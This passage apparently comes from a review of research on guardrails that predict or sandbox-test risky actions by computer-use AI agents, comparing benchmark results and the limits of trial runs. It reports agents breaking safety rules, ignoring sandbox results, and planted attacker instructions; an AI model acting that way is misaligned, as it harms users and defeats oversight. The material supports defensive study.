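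The test is harder than a guardrail's job in one respect, because predicting whether the fourth action will be risky requires predicting what the agent will choose to do in the meantime. A guardrail could instead estimate whether the current action makes harm likely if the agent then follows a specified policy, such as stopping and asking the user. Poor recall at longer horizons therefore reflects errors in predicting both the environment and the agent's choices.

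### Altered and inverted predictions

If an agent becomes safer because it understands the predictions, corrupting them should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues altered the enforced predictions on HarnessAudit in five ways. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or with filler of about the same length, garbled its key words, or inverted the prediction so that safe actions appeared risky and risky ones appeared safe.

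When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take such results as evidence that safety gains need not come from the content of the predictions. But the first four alterations kept the original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the check could still block the right actions. These tests show that Qwen could stay safe without a useful explanation, but they don't show whether it still needed a useful prediction. For Gemini, deleting, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both safety adherence and task completion.

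Inversion also reversed the verdict. The table lists safety adherence first, then task completion. The last row uses the result of a trial run in a copy of the environment instead of the prediction.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100 / 4.7 |
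| Trial run in a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Inverted predictions produced the highest safety adherence in the table for every model. This is probably because most proposed actions are safe, so the inverted check blocked most of them and left the agent few chances to break rules. Safety adherence alone is therefore not enough to tell a good guardrail from one that stops the agent from working.

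### Why SafePred's results look better

With SafePred, the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 22 to 34 per cent on OS-Harm and from 51 to 96 per cent on WASP. An agent that did nothing would score zero on this measure, so the gains do not come from inactivity.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Chen and colleagues' agent was much weaker to begin with, and their guardrail also helped it rewrite its plan, which could improve its work as well as its safety. The biggest gains came on WASP, where the danger is an instruction planted by an attacker. Recognising such an instruction may be easier than noticing that an ordinary file is outside the agent's permissions.

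The choice of world model also affects performance. SafePred's main results used Qwen3-Max, a large model. With four of the six world models that Chen and colleagues tried, the agent followed the rules in 92 to 94 per cent of OS-Harm tasks and completed 19 to 24 per cent, about the same success rate as with no guardrail.

The studies also measured safety differently. In SafePred's tests, a language model judged whether the agent had kept the rules, and such a judge can overlook a changed setting or a lost file. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) checks the state of the computer after the task, including its files, permissions and settings. Its 45 tasks have harmless instructions but contain hazards, such as a file that the agent might overwrite. The best guardrail tested classified single actions correctly 79.9 per cent of the time, but did much worse on actions from these hazardous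 tasks. It reduced the number of tasks completed unsafely only from 17 to 15. This guardrail judged actions without a separate forecast, so the result is not a direct test of SafePred, but it shows that a guardrail can score well on single actions and still prevent few unsafe outcomes across whole tasks.

### Running the action in a copy

Software is easier to simulate than roads or robots because a program can often copy it. A guardrail can run a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's environment, and inspect the result. If the command deletes the wrong folder in the copy, the guardrail can block the real command. The guardrail doesn't need a language model to predict what the command will do to the file system, because the same code runs in both places.

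The copy is accurate only for what it contains. It usually leaves out other users, so it cannot show that a colleague will open a shared file a minute later or act on a misleading email. Even a perfect copy can go out of date if somebody edits the real file between the trial and the action.

A sandbox also can't copy remote services. A company can copy its own database, for example, but not its bank's computers. If the sandbox is connected to the real bank, a trial payment moves real money. Otherwise, the designers have to simulate the bank, and that simulation may be inaccurate.

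A trial of one action also leaves out later steps. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. A trial of the move would show only that the file had changed folders. The guardrail could continue the trial for several steps, but it would then have to predict what the agent and everyone else would do.

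In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the current state and checked the result against the available safety rules. Gemini's safety adherence rose from 72.2 with ordinary predictions to 82.4 with this method, and its task completion rose slightly. For Qwen and GLM, adherence was almost the same as with predictions, and both agents still broke rules. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the agents ignoring the trial results in later decisions. The experiment was a favourable case, because researchers can copy a benchmark environment far more completely than a working office with its colleagues, customers and bank.
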